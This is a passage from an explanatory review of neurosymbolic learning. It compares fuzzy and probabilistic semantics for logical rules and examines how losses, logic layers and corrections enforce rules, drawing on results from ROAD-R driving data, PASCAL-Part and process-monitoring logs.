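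The same paper proposes a compromise, APRICOT, which stores the table of allowed combinations as a chain of small matrices and compresses it whenever it grows too large. This keeps most of the connections between the rules. APRICOT was as accurate as exact compilation where that was possible, and it still worked on larger problems, although a few of its runs also failed to converge.

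## When do degrees of truth and probabilities give different answers?

Fuzzy logic and probability always agree when every concept is certain, because both then reduce to ordinary logic.

Product logic also gives the exact probability when the concepts are independent and each appears only once in the rule, as in "pedestrian or red light". The parts of such a rule share no concepts, so they are independent too. The other two t-norms usually give a different value from the probability even in this case.

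### One rule written in two ways

Suppose a car should brake if it is moving and there is a pedestrian, or if it is moving and the light is red. With A for "moving", B for "pedestrian" and C for "red light", the condition for braking is "(A and B) or (A and C)". A shorter version, "A and (B or C)", means the same thing. The table gives the values of both versions, and of two simpler formulas, when A, B and C are independent and each has the value 0.5.

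| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (A and C) | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| A and (B or C) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A or not A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, product logic gives each "and" a value of 0.25 and combines them as 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. The subtraction is meant to avoid counting cases in which both "ands" are true twice. It subtracts 0.0625, which would be right if the two "ands" were independent. But both contain A, so they are both true exactly when A, B and C are all true, which has a probability of 0.125. Subtracting 0.125 instead gives the correct probability of 0.375.

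How a rule is written also changes the training signal. In the short version, the derivative of the product value with respect to B is a · (1 − c), which is 0.25 here. In the long version, it is a · (1 − a · c), which is 0.375. Training on the long version therefore raises "pedestrian" and "red light" 1.5 times as strongly as training on the short version. The derivative for "moving" is 0.75 in both.

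A formula's exact probability doesn't depend on how it is written. As Derkinderen and colleagues explain, probabilistic logic adds a layer on top of ordinary logic, whereas fuzzy logic replaces it. Within each possible world, ordinary logic determines whether a formula is true. Equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability. Fuzzy logic calculates a formula's value from its parts as written. In an example from *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), b has the value 0.3, but product logic gives the equivalent formula "b and b" the value 0.09.

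Changing the t-norm only changes which formulas get the wrong value. Gödel logic handles the repeated A correctly but gives "A or not A" a value of 0.5, although the statement can't be false. Łukasiewicz logic handles "A or not A" correctly but gives the two versions of the braking rule different values, 0 and 0.5.

"A or not A" contains no information about A, so it should have no effect on training. But if the network gives A the value a, product logic gives the rule the value 1 − a + a², whose derivative is 2a − 1. Training therefore pushes a value of 0.9 towards 1 and a value of 0.1 towards 0, making the network more confident without any evidence. Few people would write this rule on purpose, but other rules that mention a concept more than once can have a similar, milder effect.

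*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls it "misguided" to use fuzzy operators to combine probabilities, such as the probability that an image shows a 5. This criticism matters most when someone reads the result as the model's confidence. A training penalty can be useful without being a correct probability, as long as its gradient improves the predictions.

### A perfect score without a solution

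A fuzzy model can satisfy a rule completely without reaching a true/false solution. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with the rule "A or B or C" under Łukasiewicz logic. If all three values are 0.34, their sum is above 1, so the rule is fully true and training stops. Rounding the values then makes A, B and C all false, which breaks the rule.

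Even contradictory rules can get a perfect score. Take these four:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

Every true/false assignment breaks exactly one of the four rules, so the probability of satisfying all four is 0. When A and B are both 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic gives a value of 1 to each rule and to all four combined. The combined value is 0.5 under Gödel logic and 0.32 under product logic. No other values of A and B score higher in any of the three logics, so an optimiser would settle on "half true" for both, even though the rules contradict each other.

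Fuzzy logic needs far less computation than exact probabilities, because the time needed to compute its loss grows only in proportion to the size of the rules. It is less clear which approach better avoids local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change makes the loss worse. Training with Gödel logic, a type of fuzzy logic, easily gets stuck without added noise. Exact probabilities avoid local minima if the model can adjust the probability of every possible world separately, but most probabilistic models can't do this.

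Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, propose a compromise between fuzzy and exact calculation. Their method starts with the approximation described earlier, which multiplies the rules' separate probabilities. In Sudoku, a row and a column share a cell, and if the program handles them separately, one may push that cell towards a 3 and the other towards a 4. The method therefore pauses training at intervals to measure how strongly the rules in each pair depend on each other, given the network's current predictions. It then merges the most dependent pairs and calculates each pair's joint probability exactly, within a computation limit set by the designer.

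### The independence assumption

Exact inference gives the right answer only if its input probabilities are right. Most probabilistic models predict a separate probability for each concept and multiply them, which assumes that the concepts are independent given the image.

Suppose a dashcam image contains a red blur that is either a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat, but not both. The model should give a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". A model that treats the two concepts as independent cannot do this. To rule out both together, it must give one concept, say "pedestrian", a probability of 0, but then "pedestrian only" also has a probability of 0. If it gives each concept 0.5, all four combinations get 0.25, including "neither". The probability of "stop" is then 0.75, although the car should stop in either case.

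Training on the label "stop" makes this worse. An independent model can give "stop" a probability of 1 only if it gives the pedestrian or the red light a probability of 1, so training pushes one of them towards 1. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for every rule, an independent model satisfies the rule with probability 1 only if the concepts it gives a probability of 0 or 1 make the rule true whatever the values of the others.

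The researchers use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If a model treats the lamps as independent and gives them probabilities r and g of being on, the rule has a probability of 1 − r · g, which reaches 1 only if r or g is 0. The researchers started training from models that gave "both on" a probability of 0.7. The independent models became certain that one particular lamp was off, although the rule doesn't specify which. Models with a separate probability for each of the four combinations reached a wider range of answers, but they also leaned towards certainty. Rewarding uncertainty during training corrected this, but only when the weight of the reward was carefully chosen.

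Independence can also make training harder. If two digits have the sum 3, there are four possible readings. An independent model that divides its belief between two of these also gives some probability to wrong sums, so each reading is an isolated best solution. If the model has settled on a wrong reading, its loss must rise before it can reach the right one. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the loss is convex for every rule if the model can represent any distribution, which rules out isolated solutions like these. For independent models, the loss is convex only for rules that directly state the values of some concepts, such as "A and not B". These results concern the predicted probabilities, but a network's parameters can still be hard to train.

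According to the same paper, fuzzy methods implicitly assume independence. For the two lamps, product and Gödel logic also force one value to 0. Łukasiewicz logic doesn't, because under it the rule is fully true whenever r + g ≤ 1. Both lamps can therefore have the value 0.5, even though treating these values as independent probabilities gives a 0.25 probability that both lamps are on.

### A dispute about negative examples

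In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blame the bias on the training data. Van Krieken and colleagues had trained only on examples that obey the rule, whereas the usual method also trains on examples that break it.

To test this, Faronius and Dos Martires represented each lamp by an MNIST image, with a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off". They trained DeepProbLog on 3,200 pairs, labelled only by whether the pair obeyed the rule. The independent model learned to recognise all four combinations. When they left out the rule-breaking pairs, it predicted "both off" for every pair, even when both lamps were on. A network with one output for each combination did badly even when trained with the rule-breaking pairs, because it gave most of the probability to the same output for every permitted pair. Faronius and Dos Martires conclude that independence helps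 learning.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this task is unusually easy to learn from. Only a pair with both lamps on breaks the rule, so a pair labelled as breaking it must be two 1s. Once the network recognises a 1, it can learn what a 0 looks like from pairs that contain one of each.

They therefore added a task in which the label indicates only whether two digits, each a 0 or a 1, are different. As with heads and tails in the earlier two-coin task, swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label correct. All 20 runs of the independent model learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped the digits. The labels don't determine which meaning is right, so a good model would reflect this uncertainty by giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differ. An independent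 model can't do this, for the same reason as with the pedestrian and the red light.

The researchers compared the independent model with two others that are more flexible. One has an output for each combination of digits, and the other predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. They also tried a loss that rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. The table gives the percentage of digits recognised and the calibration error, which is the gap in percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy. All five versions predicted more than 99% of the labels correctly.

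| Model and loss | Lamps: digits | Lamps: calibration error | Different digits: digits | Different digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| One output per combination, usual loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| One output per combination, even spread | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
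| One digit after the other, even spread | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

With the usual loss, the model that drops independence and predicts one digit after the other was exactly as overconfident as the independent one. The even-spread loss greatly reduced the overconfidence, but it also lowered this model's accuracy on the lamps. No version did best on both tasks, so a designer would need to know beforehand whether the labels determine the concepts.

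The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When the image is clear and the labels determine the concepts, the correct answer is certain, and an independent model can represent it and often learns it. But if the labels leave several meanings open, or a parked truck blocks part of the view, the concepts in the correct answer may depend on each other, and an independent model can't represent that dependence.

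### Models that allow dependence

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes independence as a modelling choice. DeepProbLog's basic facts are independent, but its rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. For the red blur, a programmer could add a hidden fact with probability 0.5, a rule that there is a pedestrian if the fact is true, and a rule that there is a red light if it is false. This gives exactly the right distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues accept the point in their 2025 paper, but add that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs without such hidden facts.

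Averaging several independent models has a similar effect. If one model gives the pedestrian case a probability of 1 and another gives the red-light case a probability of 1, their average gives each case 0.5. However, the 2024 paper shows that the number of models needed to represent every possible distribution of belief can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Researchers have also used diffusion models to drop the independence assumption.

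Neural probabilistic soft logic (NeuPSL), which Pryor and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines fuzzy logic with probability. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes it as a probability distribution over all assignments of degrees of truth, with rules evaluated in Łukasiewicz logic. NeuPSL builds on probabilistic soft logic, which gives each rule a weight. The probability density of an assignment is proportional to e^(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …), where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and tᵢ is its degree of truth.

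Suppose the only rule is "if stressed, then smokes", with a weight of 2. If "stressed" is 0.9 and "smokes" is 0.4, the rule's degree of truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. An assignment that fully satisfies the rule is e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7, times as probable as this one. The distribution covers all the concepts together, so they can depend on one another.

*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) shows that finding the most probable assignment in probabilistic soft logic is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. But the solution can contain values between true and false. For the red blur, the rules "pedestrian or red light" and "not both" are fully true whenever the two values add up to 1, so 0.5 and 0.5 get the same score as 1 and 0.

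## Do the rules guarantee that outputs obey them?

The rules guarantee that outputs obey them only if the model applies them to every prediction as hard constraints. A logic loss applies them only during training, so it makes violations rarer but can't rule them out, as a logic layer can. A Logic Tensor Network can use its rules to choose an output and still choose one that breaks a rule, because it treats the rules as soft constraints.

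Researchers classify LTNs in different ways for this reason. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) groups them with reasoning layers, because an LTN can calculate the degree of truth of every possible output and return the output with the highest degree. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) lists LTN software among the tools that can't guarantee compliance.

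An LTN can use a rule to choose its output and still break that rule. Suppose an LTN must choose between "stop" and "go". Its network gives "go" 0.9, "stop" 0.1 and "red light" 0.6, and the rule is "if red light, then stop". Under the product S-implication, the rule has the value 1 if the output is "stop" and 0.4 if it is "go". The usual "for all" formula with p = 2 combines the rule's value with the network's value for each output, giving 0.36 for "stop" and 0.57 for "go", so the LTN outputs "go" despite the red light. This can't happen in MNIST addition because the LTN calculates the sum from the digits it has predicted.

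### The semantic loss

The semantic loss measures how likely a network's outputs are to satisfy a rule if each output is an independent probability. Xu and colleagues derived it from conditions that such a loss should meet. For example, a stricter rule should never have a lower loss, and outputs that exactly describe a permitted case should have a loss of 0. They prove that only one formula meets all their conditions, apart from a constant factor:

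loss = −log Σ ( ∏ pᵢ · ∏ (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum covers every true/false assignment that satisfies the rule. For each assignment, the first product covers the concepts that are true, and the second covers those that are false.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three classes is true, and the network's outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

| True class | Probability |
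|---|---|
| first | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |

The total is 0.582, and the loss is −log 0.582, or about 0.54. The remaining 0.418 is 0.216 for no class and 0.202 for two or three classes at once.

The derivatives of the total are 0.46 for the first output, −0.39 for the second and −0.38 for the third. Training therefore raises the first output and lowers the others, which makes the network more confident in the class it already ranks highest. The calculation doesn't use the correct class, so it also works on unlabelled images. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the same three outputs satisfy the rule completely and give no training signal. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried fuzzy logic for comparison, because one way of writing the rule always had a value of 1.

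In 2018, the semantic loss came close to the best methods for learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and sometimes beat them. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

| Dataset and number of labelled images | Same network without the rule | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
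| MNIST, all | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Fashion (pictures of clothing), 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 79.6 |

The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run, and another method soon beat it by 5 points. Most of the gain on MNIST probably came from pushing the network toward confident predictions. A network trained with an older penalty that discourages uncertainty, without any logical rule, reached 96.3% with 100 labelled images.

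The semantic loss reduces violations far more visibly when the rules are complex. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid, and in another it had to rank four types of sushi by a person's taste. Without the loss, only 7.0% of the predicted paths and 2.7% of the rankings were valid. With it, the figures rose to 69.9% and 55.3%, so many predictions still broke the rules.

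Outputs can violate a rule even when the semantic loss is low. If the rule requires at least one of three concepts and each has a probability of 0.4, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 and the loss is 0.24. But all three probabilities are below 0.5, so a program that rounds them outputs none of the concepts and violates the rule.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn the same calculation into a layer. The semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) gives each combination of outputs y for an input x the probability

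P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network would give to y without the rules, and c is 1 if the rules permit y and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-class example, c removes the five impossible combinations, and Z is 0.582. The three permitted combinations get probabilities of 0.866 (0.504 / 0.582), 0.093 and 0.041. The layer then returns the most probable combination, which must be a permitted one because the impossible ones all have probability 0.

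The division by Z also makes the concepts depend on each other. If a rule permits exactly one of "pedestrian" and "red light", and the network independently gives each a probability of 0.5, the layer gives "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. The layer can represent further dependence if q is an average of several independent models.

Training with the layer minimises −log P of the correct output, which equals −log q + log Z. The semantic loss is −log Z, so the log Z term here has the opposite sign. An SPL therefore doesn't train the network itself to avoid impossible outputs, and removing the layer after training would remove the guarantee that outputs obey the rules.

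Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with a plain network, the semantic loss, and the semantic loss with an added term that discourages uncertainty. They used the 4 × 4 grids, the sushi rankings, and 12 × 12 maps from the computer game Warcraft, in which the network had to find the easiest route across varied terrain. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right and the percentage that obeyed the rules.

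| | Grid: right | Grid: obeyed | Ranking: right | Ranking: obeyed | Game map: right | Game map: obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 15.0 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Semantic loss with added term | 30.1 | 91.6 | 18.2 | 96.0 | – | – |
| SPL | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

All the SPL's rankings were valid, but only about one in five was correct. On the game maps, the share of squares the model classified correctly fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. This drop is less serious than it looks, since a valid route can differ from the reference route in many squares and still be almost as good.

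The layer needs knowledge compilation, so its main limitation is the size of the compiled rules. The time to calculate Z grows with the product of the sizes of the circuits for q and c. A more compact version puts the network's probabilities directly into the circuit for the rules. Ahmed and colleagues used this version for the smaller tasks but not for the game maps, where they report a compiled circuit size of 10¹⁰. Finding the most probable output exactly also requires a special form of q, so in practice the layer may return a valid output that is not quite the most probable.

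### CCN+

In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues enforce rules without calculating the probability of every combination of outputs, using a layer that corrects the network's outputs one at a time in a fixed order. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), a compiler first rewrites each rule so that its conclusion concerns an output later in the order than those in its conditions. At prediction time, the layer adjusts each output to satisfy the rules whose conclusions concern it.

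A network might give "pushing an object" 0.8 and "pedestrian" 0.3, which violates the rule that anyone pushing an object is a pedestrian. If "pushing an object" comes first, the layer can raise "pedestrian" to 0.8. If "pedestrian" comes first, the layer uses the equivalent rule "if not a pedestrian, then not pushing an object" and can lower "pushing an object" to 0.3. Both results satisfy the rule, but they describe different scenes, so the order affects accuracy.

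Early corrections must also leave a permitted value for every later output. For example, if A requires C and B forbids C, the compiled rules must ensure that A and B are never both true. Compilation can therefore add many rules, but each prediction then needs only one pass through the outputs.

The guarantee didn't reduce accuracy in the published tests. CCN+, whose training loss takes the corrections into account, did better than ordinary networks on 19 datasets. In reported tests of PiShield, a software package with layers of this kind, the layers raised a standard accuracy score for predicting gene functions from 0.225 to 0.241. They can also enforce linear inequalities, such as the requirement that a patient's highest recorded temperature is at least as high as the lowest.

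No known layer can handle every set of rules efficiently, for the same reasons that make exact inference hard in DeepProbLog. Dickens and colleagues write that researchers therefore restrict the rules or accept approximate answers.

### The ROAD-R requirements

The most detailed evidence on compliance in realistic images comes from driving videos. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical rules to an existing dataset of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and marked each box with some of 41 concepts: 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations. These concepts are the final outputs, with no separate label such as "stop". The training data give their correct values, and the rules state which concepts can occur together.

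The researchers wrote a set of rules by hand and removed those that followed from others. They then kept only the rules that every annotated box satisfied, which left 243.

| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts exclude each other | 214 | A traffic light can't be both red and green. |
| One concept requires another, or one of several | 27 | Anything that is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. |
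| At least one concept from a list must be present | 2 | Every box contains an agent. |

Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations. They describe only what can happen, so they don't include norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". Giunchiglia and colleagues considered the work of writing the rules negligible compared with annotating the videos.

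They then trained six standard video detectors on the data without using the rules. A concept counts as present if the detector gives it a value above a chosen threshold. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, where violations were rarest, and 99% did at 0.9. More accurate detectors did not necessarily obey the rules more often.

These percentages probably overstate how often the detectors contradicted themselves, because many violations were probably omissions. A prediction with no concepts breaks exactly two rules, because it has neither an agent nor a location. The average prediction also broke about two rules, and violations were most common at the highest threshold, where the fewest concepts count as present. But all six detectors did sometimes contradict themselves by reporting a traffic light as both red and green.

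### Losses and corrections on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues first added a fuzzy logic loss, which sums, over all the rules, one minus each rule's degree of truth. They tried three t-norms and three weights for the loss. None of these significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the rules.

A likely reason is that a prediction can satisfy almost all the rules and still break some. For example, a prediction with no concepts satisfies 241 of the 243 rules, or 99.2%. Training can reduce the total loss through small improvements on many rules without making any single prediction satisfy them all.

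The researchers also corrected the detector's predictions by giving each one to a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies all the rules. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but here the solver took at most about a thousandth of a second.

The result depends on how the designer penalises changes. One policy penalised every change equally, so it changed as few concepts as possible. Another gave larger penalties for changing concepts that the detector usually recognises well and values it was confident about. Suppose a detector recognises red and green lights equally well and scores a box 0.9 for "red" and 0.55 for "green". The first policy could remove either label, while the second would remove "green".

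The table averages the published results for the six detectors. The score is frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right boxes and gives them the right concepts. A box counts as found if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

| Method | Mean score | Detectors that improved | Guarantees compliance |
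|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged detectors | 29.6 | – | no |
| Product loss | 29.8 | 3 of 6 | no |
| Gödel loss | 29.6 | 4 of 6 | no |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 30.3 | 4 of 6 | no |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.3 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 29.6 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 30.4 | 5 of 6 | yes |

The table shows that a designer can get full compliance with almost no loss of accuracy if the corrections account for the detector's reliability. The gains in accuracy are less certain. Each result is the best of several weights or thresholds, which favours the new methods over the unchanged detectors, and the weighted correction alone raised the mean by less than 0.1.

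Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, later explained how they fitted the fuzzy loss into memory. A detector considers tens of thousands of possible boxes, and the usual method builds a table with an entry for every combination of box, rule and concept. They estimated that with 200 rules and 50 concepts, training on ten video frames would need more than 100 GiB of graphics memory. Most rules mention only two concepts, so their method goes through the concepts one by one and updates only the rules that contain each. It handled all 243 rules with less than 25 GiB, while the usual method could handle at most 40.

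They used it to train the most accurate of the detectors on different shares of the annotated data:

| Loss | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 24.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 33.4 |
| Gödel | 26.3 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.2 | 29.1 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Product | 24.5 | 27.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 | 33.3 |

The rules helped most when annotated data were scarce. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the detector without rules scored slightly lower with all the data than with 75% of it. Each score also comes from the training checkpoint that did best on the evaluation data, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

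The product t-norm, the strongest all-round choice in the earlier comparisons, made almost no difference here. The form of the rules may explain why Łukasiewicz did better. For "not both a and b", the Łukasiewicz gradient is 0 unless a and b add up to more than 1, so the rule changes the outputs only when they conflict. The main weakness of Łukasiewicz, the lack of a gradient for long conjunctions, doesn't arise here, because the loss averages the rules.

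Stoian and colleagues then added unlabelled video, equal in amount to the 10% of annotated data. This helped all three t-norms only when the detector was first trained for a while without the rules. The product t-norm's score then rose from 24.5 to 27.2, the highest of the three. Learning from the annotated examples before enforcing the rules had also helped in the early work on semantic-based regularization.

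CCN+ combines training with a guarantee that outputs obey the rules, and it doesn't need a separate solver. PiShield reports an average score of 30.3 on ROAD-R, compared with 28.8 for detectors without the layer.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended guarantees to other kinds of rules and inputs. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kurscheidt and colleagues on a probabilistic layer for algebraic constraints on numerical quantities.

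A designer can also check a trained network instead of adding a layer. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses frames from ROAD-R to test whether small changes to an image could make a system break rules that it had satisfied. The system had one network that recognised objects (97.2% accuracy) and another that chose the car's action (96.3%). The method bounds how far the outputs could move under any change up to a given size. A positive result guarantees that the system still obeys the rules, but only for images close to the one tested. Most of the computation and most of the imprecision in the bounds came from the networks rather than the rules.

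Some descriptions still don't clearly distinguish a loss from a guarantee. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes the object detector MOD-CL as using a constrained loss while "ensuring outputs satisfy predefined logical requirements". A loss can't ensure this by itself, so the detector would also need a layer or a correction step to enforce the requirements.

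### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee ensures that a model's outputs are consistent with each other, or that the label is consistent with the predicted concepts, but not that they are correct. For example, a program could obey all 243 ROAD-R rules by ignoring the video and giving every box the concepts of one correctly annotated box. The rules also apply to one box at a time, so checking them can't reveal a pedestrian if the detector drew no box around them.

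The guarantee can also depend on the threshold for counting a concept as present. The ROAD-R correction moves a changed value just past the threshold, for example to 0.501 when the threshold is 0.5. If another part of the car's software used a threshold of 0.6, that part would drop the added concept and the violation could return.

A logic layer also doesn't guarantee that the predicted concepts are right. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) defines "symbol correctness" as whether the values that reach the logic layer match the true ones. Marconato and colleagues point out that wrong concepts also undermine formal verification. For example, a proof that a car always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian" is of little use if that output doesn't correspond to actual pedestrians.

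Finally, the rules may be wrong or incomplete. A rule that traffic lights never show green and amber together would be wrong in some countries. ROAD-R also omits the valid rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some annotations broke it by mistake. A detector that complies with all 243 rules can therefore still report a cyclist as doing both.

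## Do rules improve accuracy, data efficiency and generalisation?

Rules help most when training data are scarce, or when the test cases differ from the training cases in a way the rules cover. MNIST addition shows both effects, but its one rule is exactly true and determines every label. On tasks without such a rule, the gains are smaller and uneven, and badly managed rules can ruin a model.

### Objects and their parts

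*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) was the first paper to apply a Logic Tensor Network (LTN) to photographs. It used PASCAL-Part, a set of 10,103 images with labelled boxes around 20 types of object and 39 types of part. The LTN had to name the contents of each box and decide, for each pair of boxes, whether one shows a part of the other.

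For each box, the LTN received the position and the class scores from Fast R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time, rather than pixels. The rules encoded general knowledge about parts, for example that any part of a cat is a tail or a muzzle, that a whole cat is not part of anything else, and that two things can't be parts of each other.

The table gives the results for indoor objects, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that finds every object of a type without false alarms scores 1.

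| Task | Baseline | LTN with rules | LTN with rules, half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0.756 (Fast R-CNN) | 0.800 | 0.767 |
| Detect part-of pairs | 0.172 (overlap test) | 0.598 | 0.623 |

The large gain on part-of pairs is weak evidence that rules help, because the baseline does not learn from the labelled pairs. It is a handwritten test of whether one box lies mostly inside another and the two types are compatible. An LTN trained on the same examples without rules is a fairer comparison, and it scored lower than the LTN with rules on both tasks.

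For animals and vehicles, Fast R-CNN beat the LTN with rules by 0.05 and 0.037. Donadello and colleagues give no spread across runs, but the part-of score rose when they removed half the data, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths, such as the 0.044 gain in naming indoor objects, could arise by chance. They also report no half-data result for an LTN without rules, so the test doesn't show that the rules made up for the missing examples.

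The test with faulty labels is more informative. Donadello and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training boxes and pairs. Both LTNs got worse, but the one with rules declined less, and its lead grew as the share of wrong labels rose.

Rinaldi and Serafini write that later image studies "consistently" found a benefit from adding logical knowledge. Serafini helped create LTNs. The 2017 results support the claim only for indoor objects. Their survey also lists uses in medicine, biology and recommendation, where general rules compensate for missing data on new users and products. In image generation, Upreti and Belle (2026) report in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* that an LTN improved adherence to rules without loss of quality, but they tested it only on simple synthetic data and MNIST.

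### Predicting how a case will end

Companies and hospitals log each step of a loan application or a patient's stay, and predictive process monitoring uses the steps so far to forecast the outcome. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (De Santis, Park and Zanichelli, 2026) tested LTNs on four real logs covering sepsis patients, two sets of loan applications, and traffic fines. Each case has one of two outcomes.

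The rules concern the order and timing of steps and the details of the case. For example, a rule might be that elderly patients who don't receive antibiotics within two hours of surgery develop complications. Experts write the rules, or process-mining software extracts them from the logs.

The baselines are an LSTM and a Transformer, two standard sequence networks. The researchers trained every model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the F1 scores over five runs.

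| Model | Sepsis | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 | Traffic fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 70.6 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.3 |
| LSTM in LTN, labels only | 69.1 ± 4.2 | 53.2 ± 0.6 | 69.7 ± 0.1 | 67.3 ± 0.6 |
| LSTM in LTN, all rules | 18.8 ± 3.0 | 45.0 ± 5.5 | 66.3 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.4 |
| LSTM in LTN, two-stage | 75.8 ± 0.9 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 70.7 ± 0.9 | 68.2 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer | 73.8 ± 0.4 | 51.9 ± 0.9 | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 67.3 ± 0.1 |
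| Transformer in LTN, labels only | 66.8 ± 4.7 | 55.4 ± 0.8 | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 67.3 ± 0.1 |
| Transformer in LTN, all rules | 19.2 ± 4.8 | 33.8 ± 2.7 | 66.1 ± 0.7 | 41.8 ± 1.9 |
| Transformer in LTN, two-stage | 75.6 ± 1.0 | 62.1 ± 0.4 | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 0.1 |

Two-stage training with rules beat the plain network in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 10.3 points, but not all of the improvement came from the rules. The largest gain was the Transformer's on the 2012 loans, where 3.5 of the 10.3 points came from training on the labels with the LTN loss, before the researchers added any domain rule. The gains were small on the traffic fines, where data are plentiful.

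### Why some rules had to go

Adding all the rules at once lowered every score. On the sepsis log, accuracy fell to about 21%. With two possible outcomes, a model scores this low only if it systematically chooses the wrong one, for instance by assigning almost every patient to the rarer outcome.

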